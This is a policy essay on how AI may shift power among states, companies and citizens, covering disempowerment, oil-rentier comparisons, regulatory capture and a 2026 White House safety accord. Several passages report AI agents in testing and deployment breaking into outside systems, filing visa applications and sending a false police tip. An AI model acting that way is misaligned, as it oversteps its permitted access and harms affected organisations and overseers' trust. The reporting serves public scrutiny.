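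China also weakens the claim that political control must ruin innovation. Its best open-weight models have stayed within months of the American leaders, using far less computing power. This is better evidence about state direction than about state ownership, because the companies that built the models are mostly private and compete fiercely. The party appears to have preserved the competition that improves models while removing developers' ability to refuse its demands.

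Segal may be right that this steadiness helps China to plan, but the arrangement favours the state and is not a stable balance. AI may help it last by making companies and citizens easier to watch. Its main weakness is that it depends entirely on the party's judgement. In 2020 and 2021 the party's campaign against Chinese technology companies cost them much of their market value, and it ended only when the party changed its mind.

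## Do citizens keep their leverage if AI replaces their work?

The Chinese Communist Party can silence China's best-known businessman, but it still needs people to run the factories, staff the ministries and serve in the army. Every government has depended on its population in this way, which gives ordinary people much of their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence without a coup, a rogue machine or even a sudden jump in capability.

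Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep large institutions working for them. The first, explicit alignment, is voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second, implicit alignment, arises because institutions need people's work and thought, so a state that left its people hungry and ignorant would soon weaken itself. The researchers think implicit alignment is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

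### How a state could stop needing its citizens

Most governments get much of their money by taxing people's wages and spending, so they gain when people are healthy, skilled and employed. If AI did most of the work, a government could tax a few companies instead, and a better-educated population would add little to its budget. Governments also rely on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow their leaders. Autonomous weapons under a government's control would not refuse or stand aside. If AI drafted and interpreted most laws, the laws could become too complex for citizens to use without AI.

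Elections might continue as AI replaced people's work. But a government that lost public support would no longer face strikes, unpaid taxes or mutinies, so it would risk less by postponing a vote or ignoring what people voted for.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could use the strength they still had in one part of society to defend themselves in another. Suppose a country tries to protect wages by limiting automation. The companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising against the limits, and each concession gives them more to spend. Meanwhile AI supplies a growing share of people's news, entertainment and companionship, and a public that saw the world mostly through AI might find it harder to agree that anything was wrong. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, which limited the damage they could do, but AI systems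 could keep such ideas in circulation without human supporters.

Redistribution has a similar drawback. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens come to depend on the government for money, whereas the government used to depend on their taxes. Countries that limited automation to avoid these problems could fall behind those that did not.

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that each kind of dependence could weaken, but less reason to think that the losses must reinforce one another. They describe the links between economy, culture and state as neutral, so a strong electorate could use the same links to restrain companies. The direction of influence would depend on who was stronger at the start, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's contest model. The argument also depends on AI outcompeting people at almost everything. If AI could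 do only 80% of the work, the people who did the rest might have more leverage than before.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing income from AI to income from oil. Rentier states live mainly on resource income instead of taxing their citizens' work, and many of them neglect their people. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that live on income from AI to do the same. They argue that the powerful invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten the powerful with votes or revolt. AI removes the first reason and could weaken the second. In their example, parents may always prefer a human teacher, but that will not save the job if nobody with money has a reason to fund the school.

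Drago and Laine also suggest watching how much public revenue comes from taxes on AI companies. They would conclude that the curse was taking hold if that share rose towards what oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (about 75%). In the average rich country, all corporate taxes together provided 11.5% of public revenue in 2022. A weakness of this test is that Norway is among the most democratic countries in the world.

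In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho is more concerned with who would own the economy. He imagines governments exempting AI companies from land, energy and data rules to keep up with China. The companies then buy their suppliers and raise prices for customers who have already dismissed their staff, until a few firms with close ties to the security services own much of the world economy. Carvalho thinks cheap AI would make this less likely but would not preserve workers' leverage, because owners of capital could do without employees even if a thousand developers were competing.

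The tax base might shrink too. A family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits, its payroll and much of what it buys. If the family converted the factory to make robots, and the robots grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be few transactions to tax. Carvalho presents this as a worst case. It assumes that the rich would agree with one another, and he concedes that citizens may find allies among rival factions of the elite, as many did when they gained rights in the past.

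### Soldiers, taxpayers and the vote

The historical argument comes mainly from the sociologist Charles Tilly, whose *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) compared how European states formed over a thousand years. Rulers needed money and soldiers for war, and where other people controlled these, rulers had to bargain for them, which led to parliaments, courts and rights. But this need gave people leverage only where they were able to refuse. Russia's rulers got their soldiers and taxes largely through serfdom and made far fewer concessions.

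Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested parts of this theory with data on the size of armies in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies grew enormously once railways could move and supply them, and shrank in the late twentieth century when precise long-range weapons made large numbers of soldiers less useful. Technology has therefore already reduced the need for soldiers once, so we can test the theory by looking at what happened to their rights.

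The history of conscription supports the optimistic view that citizens can keep their political rights after the state stops conscripting them. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was sending 18-year-olds to Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Most of Western Europe has since abandoned or cut back conscription without taking the vote from anyone. Conscription also did not always bring political equality. Prussia conscripted its men from 1814, yet from 1849 until 1918 it weighted their votes by how much tax they paid.

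In *Conquered or Granted?*, a study of voting rights around the world, Przeworski (2009) found that poorer men mostly won the vote through unrest, while parties extended it to women largely to win elections. These findings fit Carvalho's view that European elites made concessions to avoid riots and strikes. They also suggest that once a group has the vote, competition between parties can protect it even if nobody needs its members as soldiers.

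The end of the draft shows that citizens' rights can survive the loss of one source of leverage. But countries that ended the draft still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, whereas AI might remove several sources of leverage at once.

### What oil can show about AI

Rentier states are the closest we have to a real example of governments that need their citizens less. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) was the first careful statistical test, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. It measured reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by national income. Among the 25 most reliant states, this share was 48% in Brunei, 13% in Norway and 3% in the Netherlands. States that relied more on oil tended to be more authoritarian, even after allowing for income, Islam and other influences. Mineral exports had a similar effect but farm exports did not, which makes sense if the cause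 is money that reaches the state without much labour.

Ross tested three explanations and found at least some support for each. Oil states can tax lightly and buy loyalty, they can spend more on their security forces, and their growth may not bring the education and new kinds of work that help democracy elsewhere. The tax explanation matters most for AI and is also the most disputed. Ross quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the region had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

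Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in far more than oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) compared each country with its own past, using data that go back to 1800, and removed worldwide trends. They found no sign that reliance on oil or minerals made countries less democratic. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalyzed the same data and argued that Haber and Menaldo could be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil had hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. During the 1970s, many governments took over their oil industries and began to collect profits that used to go to foreign companies.

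If Andersen and Ross are right, the damage depends more on who collects the money than on the resource itself. Ross cites a standard definition of a rentier state, in which foreigners pay the rents, the rents go directly to the state, and few people take part in earning them. American AI fits only the last of these conditions well. Developers have very few employees for their revenue, but many of their customers are American, and the money reaches the government only through taxes. A government that nationalised its developers, or took large stakes in them, would be much more like an oil state.

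Drago and Laine's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea shows how widely outcomes vary. Both countries had oil and mineral income of about $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman between 1971 and 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The comparison makes Oman look somewhat better than it should, because Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began only in the mid-1990s. Eibl and Hertog, whose research the comparison is based on, attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt, which Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance to weaken. Omanis received schools and hospitals but did not gain the power to replace their ruler.

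Oil is an imperfect guide to AI. It may understate the danger, because an oil state still needs people as soldiers, police officers and clerks, and oil does not make teachers or accountants replaceable. It may also overstate the danger, because most oil states had weak democratic institutions when the money arrived, whereas AI income will come first to countries with old parliaments and courts. The only close precedent is Norway, which was a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and which put the proceeds in a fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. The oil evidence is therefore more useful for understanding how a dictatorship survives than how a democracy falls.

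### Has AI begun to replace workers?

These arguments are about the future unless AI is already reducing the demand for human work. So far the evidence is mixed and the measured effects are small. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, reports that unemployment has risen by 16% in early-career jobs exposed to AI. But the study it cites, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), used American payroll records to measure employment, which had fallen by 16% among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Some of those young people will have found other work, so this does not imply an equal rise in unemployment.

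The pattern fits the first stage of what Drago and Laine call pyramid replacement, in which companies stop hiring juniors before they dismiss anyone. It also fits a simpler explanation, that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing jobs within the same company, and the gap remained.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They linked official records to surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven AI-exposed occupations, and could rule out average effects of more than a couple of per cent. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much work alone, so the study is a better guide to the effects of chatbots than to those of AI in 2026. Even so, whole jobs have proved hard to automate, as Epoch AI found when it tested models on its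 own work.

Labour's share of income has moved further, but AI probably did not cause most of the change. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that the American share has been around 60% for over a century. An official measure that covers only businesses outside farming fell to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since it began in 1947. But that share had been falling since about 2000, more than twenty years before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the rise of very large companies.

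Labour's share of national income is a poor measure of leverage. In January 2019 a handful of absences among air traffic controllers halted flights into New York's LaGuardia airport, and within hours President Trump agreed to end a 35-day government shutdown. In 1981 more than 11,000 controllers went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed them while supervisors and military staff kept most flights going. Controllers earned a tiny part of national income in both years, but they had far more leverage in 2019 because nobody could replace them. A better measure is how much of an essential service could continue if its staff walked out, but no government publishes it.

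### Can voters act in time?

If citizens lose their leverage gradually, they have time to respond while they still have the leverage they hold today. They could tax AI income, protect courts and write rights into constitutions before anyone can safely ignore voters. Norway did something like this when it set early rules for its oil money.

Citizens may not realize they are losing their leverage until late. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise for years as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. Voters in such an economy would feel richest shortly before they lost their leverage. People also tend to think they are less at risk than other workers. Carvalho cites a 2023 American survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers, but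 only 28% expected one on their own job.

Another objection is that people who do no paid work already have rights. Pensioners produce little that the state can tax, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. They have votes, savings and time to organise, and they can go to court without having a job. This is strong evidence that labour is not the only source of influence. But many workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, so a government that attacked pensioners would anger workers it needs. Nobody knows how secure pensioners would be in a country where nobody did paid work.

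Courts have a similar weakness, because a judgment restrains a government only if officials, and ultimately police officers and soldiers, obey it. *Youngstown* ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because his officials gave them back. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on an online forum, argues that if someone controlled an artificial superintelligence that could defeat the army, democracy would survive only if that person allowed it. This is true almost by definition, but it concerns a far more extreme case than lost jobs. As long as people fill the posts that carry out court orders, they can protect rights by refusing to help violate them, even if most other citizens are out of work.

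AI may also strengthen citizens directly. It can read a thousand-page budget, draft a legal complaint, translate between groups of migrant workers and help strangers coordinate. These uses make it easier for citizens to organise, and the contest model treats the ability to organise as the whole of society's strength. But the state gains too. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues which found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protest. Better organisation also cannot make a strike effective once nobody needs the strikers' work, though it could still help them win an election.

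### Income is not leverage

If work stops giving people leverage, they might get it from ownership or taxes instead. Most proposals of this kind would give people money, which matters a great deal to someone who has lost a job. But few of the proposals would give citizens anything they could withhold, as workers can withhold their labor.

| Proposal | What citizens would receive | What they could withhold |
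|---|---|---|
| **Token tax** | Whatever the legislature spends it on | Nothing |
| **Anthropic's pledged shares** | Whatever the fund pays for | Nothing |
| **Government stake in OpenAI** | Possibly a yearly payment | Nothing themselves; the government would hold the shares |
| **Personal share of computing power** | Rent | The computing power, if nobody can override their control |

Language models read and write text in tokens, small pieces that are often parts of words, and developers usually charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on tokens at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, a developer that billed $1 would owe 10 cents. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count, first from outside the model, then against typical usage for that kind of model, and finally by inspecting the system. Because the tax would apply where customers use the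 AI, a country without its own developers could still collect it.

The case for finding new revenue is strong. Irwin and colleagues take a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

The elasticity ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1, labour taxes can raise at most 37.5% of national income when workers receive 60% of it, 23% when they receive 30%, and 9% when they receive 10%. A government that paid for hospitals with taxes on wages would need another source of revenue long before wages disappeared.

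It is less clear that tokens are the right source of revenue. To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would exempt AI that one business sells to another. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would therefore pay nothing on those tokens, and machines would keep the advantage over employees that robot taxes are usually meant to remove. Companies could also avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own computers, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave to future research. Because AI prices are falling quickly, a percentage tax would raise less and less per task, so revenue would depend on huge growth in use.

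A token tax could deepen the dependence that Drago and Laine fear. Carvalho expects governments that lose income tax revenue to negotiate with AI companies over what replaces it, which would give the companies a say in what the state can afford. With a broad consumption tax, the state would depend on more taxpayers, but the tax would fall hardest on people with low incomes.

In October 2026 several companies offered to share their wealth. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, those shares would be worth $100 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested giving the American government 5% of OpenAI through a national fund that might pay citizens directly, as Alaska does with its oil money.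 The plan is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress. Elon Musk promised every American child one share of SpaceX, a gift worth $10.5 billion in total.

These gifts are large, but they would give each person little income if everyone shared them. Divided among about 340 million Americans, $100 billion comes to a single payment of $294 each. If the money stayed in a fund that paid out 4% a year, each person would get about $12 a year. A fund would need $8.5 trillion to pay everyone $1,000 a year at that rate. Anthropic's fund could do more good by concentrating on people who had lost their jobs, but then its managers would choose who deserved help, and citizens would have no vote on who the managers were.

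Alaska's experience shows that a government can cut payments from a public fund even when residents can vote. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, with oil revenue down, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the legislature could set the amount. Residents had nothing to withhold from the fund in response. They could vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who promised full payments, but legislators have mostly approved smaller ones. The dividend has survived because Alaskans can vote, but it has not given them a new way to defend their right to vote.

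A shareholding can give leverage if it carries enough votes to block a decision, which a 5% stake normally does not. An investor can also have more control than its share of the income would suggest. Carvalho describes an investor who buys 51% of a company that buys 51% of other companies, which do the same again, so that a $90 billion investment controls firms worth $300 billion. A public fund with a veto over a few decisions, like the one the US government obtained in US Steel, could therefore give more leverage than a much larger fund without one. But if ministers cast the vote, the leverage belongs to the government. Citizens would have it only if they could elect the fund's trustees and the government could not dismiss those trustees.

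*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is mostly about deterrence between states, but it contains the proposal closest to replacing labour's leverage. It suggests giving each person control of a slice of computing power, which they could rent out. The chips would need that person's digital key to run. If a tenth of the population refused to renew, a tenth of that computing power would stop running. Unlike a shareholder with one vote in a billion, each person who refused would take away computing power that a company was using.

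Giving citizens keys to AI chips would preserve their leverage only under strict conditions. People short of money might sign their keys away for decades, so leases would have to be brief. The chips would sit in somebody else's data centre, and its operator would have a strong incentive to bypass the lock. A government that could reissue the keys could quickly end a strike in which citizens withheld computing power. Workers have an advantage over key holders because they take their skills home with them, whereas a key gives its holder leverage only if the hardware and the courts recognise it.

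Ownership can also lose its value when the economy changes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to manufacturers. Citizens whose leverage rested on owning today's chips might lose it if the next generation of machines did not need those chips. They would have to keep renewing their stake in whatever the economy had come to depend on, and they would need political power to do so.

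## Are companies and government checking each other, or governing together?

Citizens who want to restrain an AI developer usually have to act through government officials. This works only if the officials can find out what the company is doing and have different goals from it. If officials come to depend on the company for knowledge, money or economic growth, the public can lose this check without anyone repealing a law.

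The best-known form of this is regulatory capture, which *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, defines as regulators advancing the interests of the industry they oversee instead of the public's. Influence can also run the other way, when a government protects certain companies because they serve its ends.

### How capture works

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, treat capture as a problem of hidden information. An official learns something about a company that the legislature does not know, and decides whether to report it. In a simplified version, the official gains by keeping quiet if

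kR > s

where R is what the company would lose from the report, k is the share of R that the company can turn into a benefit for the official, and s is the official's reward for reporting. Suppose a safety finding would cost a developer one month's sales. At Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, R would be about $3.9 billion. If a hundredth of one per cent of that reached the official, perhaps as a better salary in a later job, it would be worth about $390,000, more than a cabinet secretary earns in a year. As developers grow, R grows with them, but civil service pay does not.

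Most influence is subtler than this. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture can happen without corruption. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast and a few companies hold most of the resources and know far more than regulators do. Lawmakers who recognise that they don't understand the technology ask for help from people who do, many of whom work for the companies. Turning to universities only partly solves this problem, because a large majority of computer science academics have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports.

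Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early attempt to map how companies influence policy. Fifteen experts described agenda-setting (steering which problems policymakers discuss), thirteen described advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned the management of information. They worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The interviews show what well-placed people believed two years ago, but they cannot show that a company changed any particular rule.

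Research on other industries suggests that businesses influence regulators more than other groups do. Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), compared about 30 American federal rules with nearly 1,700 comments on the drafts. It found that agencies moved their final rules towards what businesses had asked for but not towards what other commenters wanted. Businesses may have sent better evidence, but an agency that gets most of its good evidence from one side will still tend to favour that side.

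Agenda-setting is harder to detect because it happens before anyone drafts a rule. *Brainrot* argues that research and policy priorities shaped partly by corporate initiatives have neglected addiction to AI and the loss of human skills. Such subjects can be neglected without anyone suppressing them if the experts whom officials invite have spent their careers on other topics.

People also move between industry and government. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and helps lead the White House's new AI task force, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. In 2025 the US Army commissioned executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as reserve officers. These moves give the government knowledge it badly needs, but they also bring in the industry's assumptions and friendships. Still, a career in business doesn't determine how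 someone behaves in office. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, made the Pentagon's written case against Anthropic.

Accusing someone of capture can also be a political tactic. When Amodei proposed laws for frontier developers in November 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported. The suspicion is reasonable in principle, because a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a start-up. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones, and that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, could try to influence a regulator too. We can't judge whether rules are good by a company's position on them, since it may ask for rules to gain an advantage and saves money by opposing them.

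### What the government gets from the companies

A government can have its own reasons to regulate an industry lightly. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell a more powerful chip to China in return for giving the government a quarter of the revenue. The government restricts such exports for national security, but it now earns more if it allows more of them. Officials also benefit from the wider boom. The Associated Press, in WNYC's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that spending on data centres has sped up the economy and lifted the stock market. A president who slowed the developers would put some of those gains at risk.

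Campaign money gives politicians a more personal interest. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. The donation does not prove that Brockman bought a decision, since people also give to politicians they already agree with, but its size makes it harder for the public to tell whether he did.

A government can favour an industry and still punish a company in it that refuses a demand, so the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic does not prove that companies and the state remain separate. The risk of punishment gives companies that want to keep the government's favour a reason to comply, which also weakens their check on the government.

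### What the companies promised in September

On 29 September 2026, after two months of reports about AI models breaking into other organisations' systems, Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House. He and six of them signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. The six executives were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of his company SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended, but neither company signed.

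Each company promised four "layers" of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
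3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The auditors' reports therefore go to the company's own board, and no public body receives them. Zuckerberg said the boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but did not promise to let the public read the results.

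The arrangement resembles financial auditing, where a board committee also deals with an outside auditor. But a listed American company must publish the auditor's opinion, a separate body inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord provides for a committee but none of these safeguards. It also does not define what makes an auditor independent. Each company is to "partner with" an auditor, so it can presumably choose and pay one it expects to be lenient.

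The accord's text sets no penalty for breaking the promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" without saying what they would be. There may be one indirect legal route through the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A public safety promise that a company never meant to keep might count as deception. But Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

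The choice of subjects in the first layer also shows agenda-setting. The text covers hacking and weapons, which are serious risks, and hacking had just caused public embarrassment. It does not mention surveillance, lost jobs, or a developer's own political power. The six companies could keep every promise in it without becoming easier for the public to restrain.

### "Not optional"

In late September, Anthropic discovered that its models had misused outside systems during testing. On 8 October, it told the State Department that one of them had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. A model had also sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the State Department processed none of the applications and found no breach of its systems.

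On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new task force, declared that all AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes this as a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over developers. The two documents differ in almost every respect except their lack of penalties:

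| | Joint Commitment, 29 September | Task force's statement, 9 October |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | The six signatories | All AI companies |
| **Main demand** | Controls, audits and board oversight | Immediate disclosure and repair of incidents |
| **Who learns of a problem** | The company's own board | The government and the owners of affected systems |
| **Status** | Voluntary | "Not optional", but with no law named |
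| **Penalty** | None | None stated |

The task force said the statement carried out the accord, which it called a "memorandum of understanding". Officials had interpreted a voluntary promise as compulsory, though the accord does not require anyone to tell the government anything.

This shows the administration was not simply letting the companies do as they liked. The demand was sensible, and the companies have good reason to comply, having seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. But because the duty rests on fear of officials rather than on law, officials can press hard on a company they dislike and overlook a friend's failure, and a citizen has no rule to enforce in court. A company also can't tell how serious an incident must be before it has to report it. If it reports everything, it may invite the kind of public rebuke Anthropic received for coming forward.

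The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build the system for companies to report breaches and that the members discussed no new laws or rules. They did commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

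Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a private Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would, among other things, define how companies report incidents. If Michael's system uses those definitions, the companies will have written the terms of a reporting duty that the government calls compulsory.

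### Is the accord a useful start?

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. The companies signed it in September, two months after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. Congress could not have moved so fast. Johnson told reporters that technological advances had already "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report. The accord also applies the same commitments to companies that disagree about safety. Amodei leads calls for a slowdown and Zuckerberg has kept Meta out of them, but both men signed.

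The argument from expertise is that only the developers know their systems well enough to control them day to day. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told reporters that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. The companies could also use it to test methods before lawmakers impose them. The signatories wrote that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and both Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord a start. California set a precedent in 2025 with a disclosure law that required safety protocols several developers had already adopted voluntarily.

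The main evidence against relying on promises is the record of earlier ones. In 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was 53% overall but 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. A company that kept its commitments without disclosing it would also score badly, so the true record may be better. But the public has no way to know, and still wouldn't under the new accord.

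The recent incidents also cast doubt on a system in which companies find and judge their own failures. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health insurer. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and then left the case off a list of incidents it published. OpenAI did not notice that its agents had accessed the websites of two American agencies until Transluce, an independent laboratory, found out. The accord's first two layers would help only if the internal teams were better at noticing such incidents, and the third only if the auditor looked in the right place.

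Anthropic spent about 80 of the 261 pages of its share prospectus on risks, including catastrophic ones. Securities law requires companies to warn investors, and investors can sue if the warnings are misleading. So potential investors have a stronger right to be told about Anthropic's dangers than people who might be harmed by them.

Critics also fear that the accord will replace legislation instead of leading to it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Amodei, who called the accord only "a start", with Sacks, who treated it as an accomplishment. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he backed a rapid expansion of data centres. The companies gained political support for building and the president gained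 an answer to public fears, so both could be satisfied for a long time without legislation.

### Has public pressure changed any decisions?

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. This unease helps to explain why the White House held its lunch, which the Associated Press described as an attempt to address Americans' fears. But the accord that resulted was voluntary, and many people who dislike the pace of AI still vote on other issues. Some of them also rely on AI. In the same poll, 21% said they had used or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot question.

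The industry had raised or promised large sums for the November midterm elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Meta planned to spend $65 million, mostly on state races. Public First supported candidates who wanted stronger safety rules, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. These are early figures, not the final cost of the campaign. Anthropic, a frontier developer, was one of the largest known donors on the "safety" side, so the contest was not simply between citizens and companies.

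Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly and the safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results are weak evidence that the safety groups' spending moved voters, because a group can have a good record by picking candidates who were going to win anyway. They are better evidence that the industry's spending could not deter every candidate from supporting regulation. Politicians may now be more willing to support regulation, though by early December no federal law had changed.

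Opponents of data centres have had more success. In September 2025 Google withdrew plans for a large site in Indianapolis just before the city council was due to vote, and Microsoft dropped one in Caledonia, Wisconsin, a few weeks later. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, found that opponents had helped to block $18 billion of American projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. The blocked projects would have cost about 2.5% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026. Companies can also build elsewhere. After Tucson's council rejected a data centre in August 2025, its developer kept pursuing the project outside the city, with a design that used less water for cooling.

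These campaigns changed decisions because a company needs permission to build on a particular site, and residents can vote out the officials who grant it. Their influence has now reached the White House. Trump said at the September meeting that the executives had agreed to give more support to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. But most of the opponents' demands concern water, noise and electricity bills, so a developer can meet them and still train whatever model it wants.

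In July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies tried to influence the models themselves by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was highly visible, and it carried unusual weight because the signatories knew the work firsthand. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. The letter may have made these decisions easier, but the summer's hacking incidents are a more obvious cause. The government did not do what the employees asked, and the accord signed two months later contains nothing about pace.

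The employees who signed the 2026 letter might have achieved more if they had withheld their work. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Those workers were asking their own employer, which needed them, to drop one project. The 2026 signatories asked a government for a much larger change and did not threaten to strike. Other campaigners have since added their own demands. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four recent open letters on AI governance that share many concerns but propose different remedies. These differences make it easier for officials to praise all four without adopting any of their proposals.

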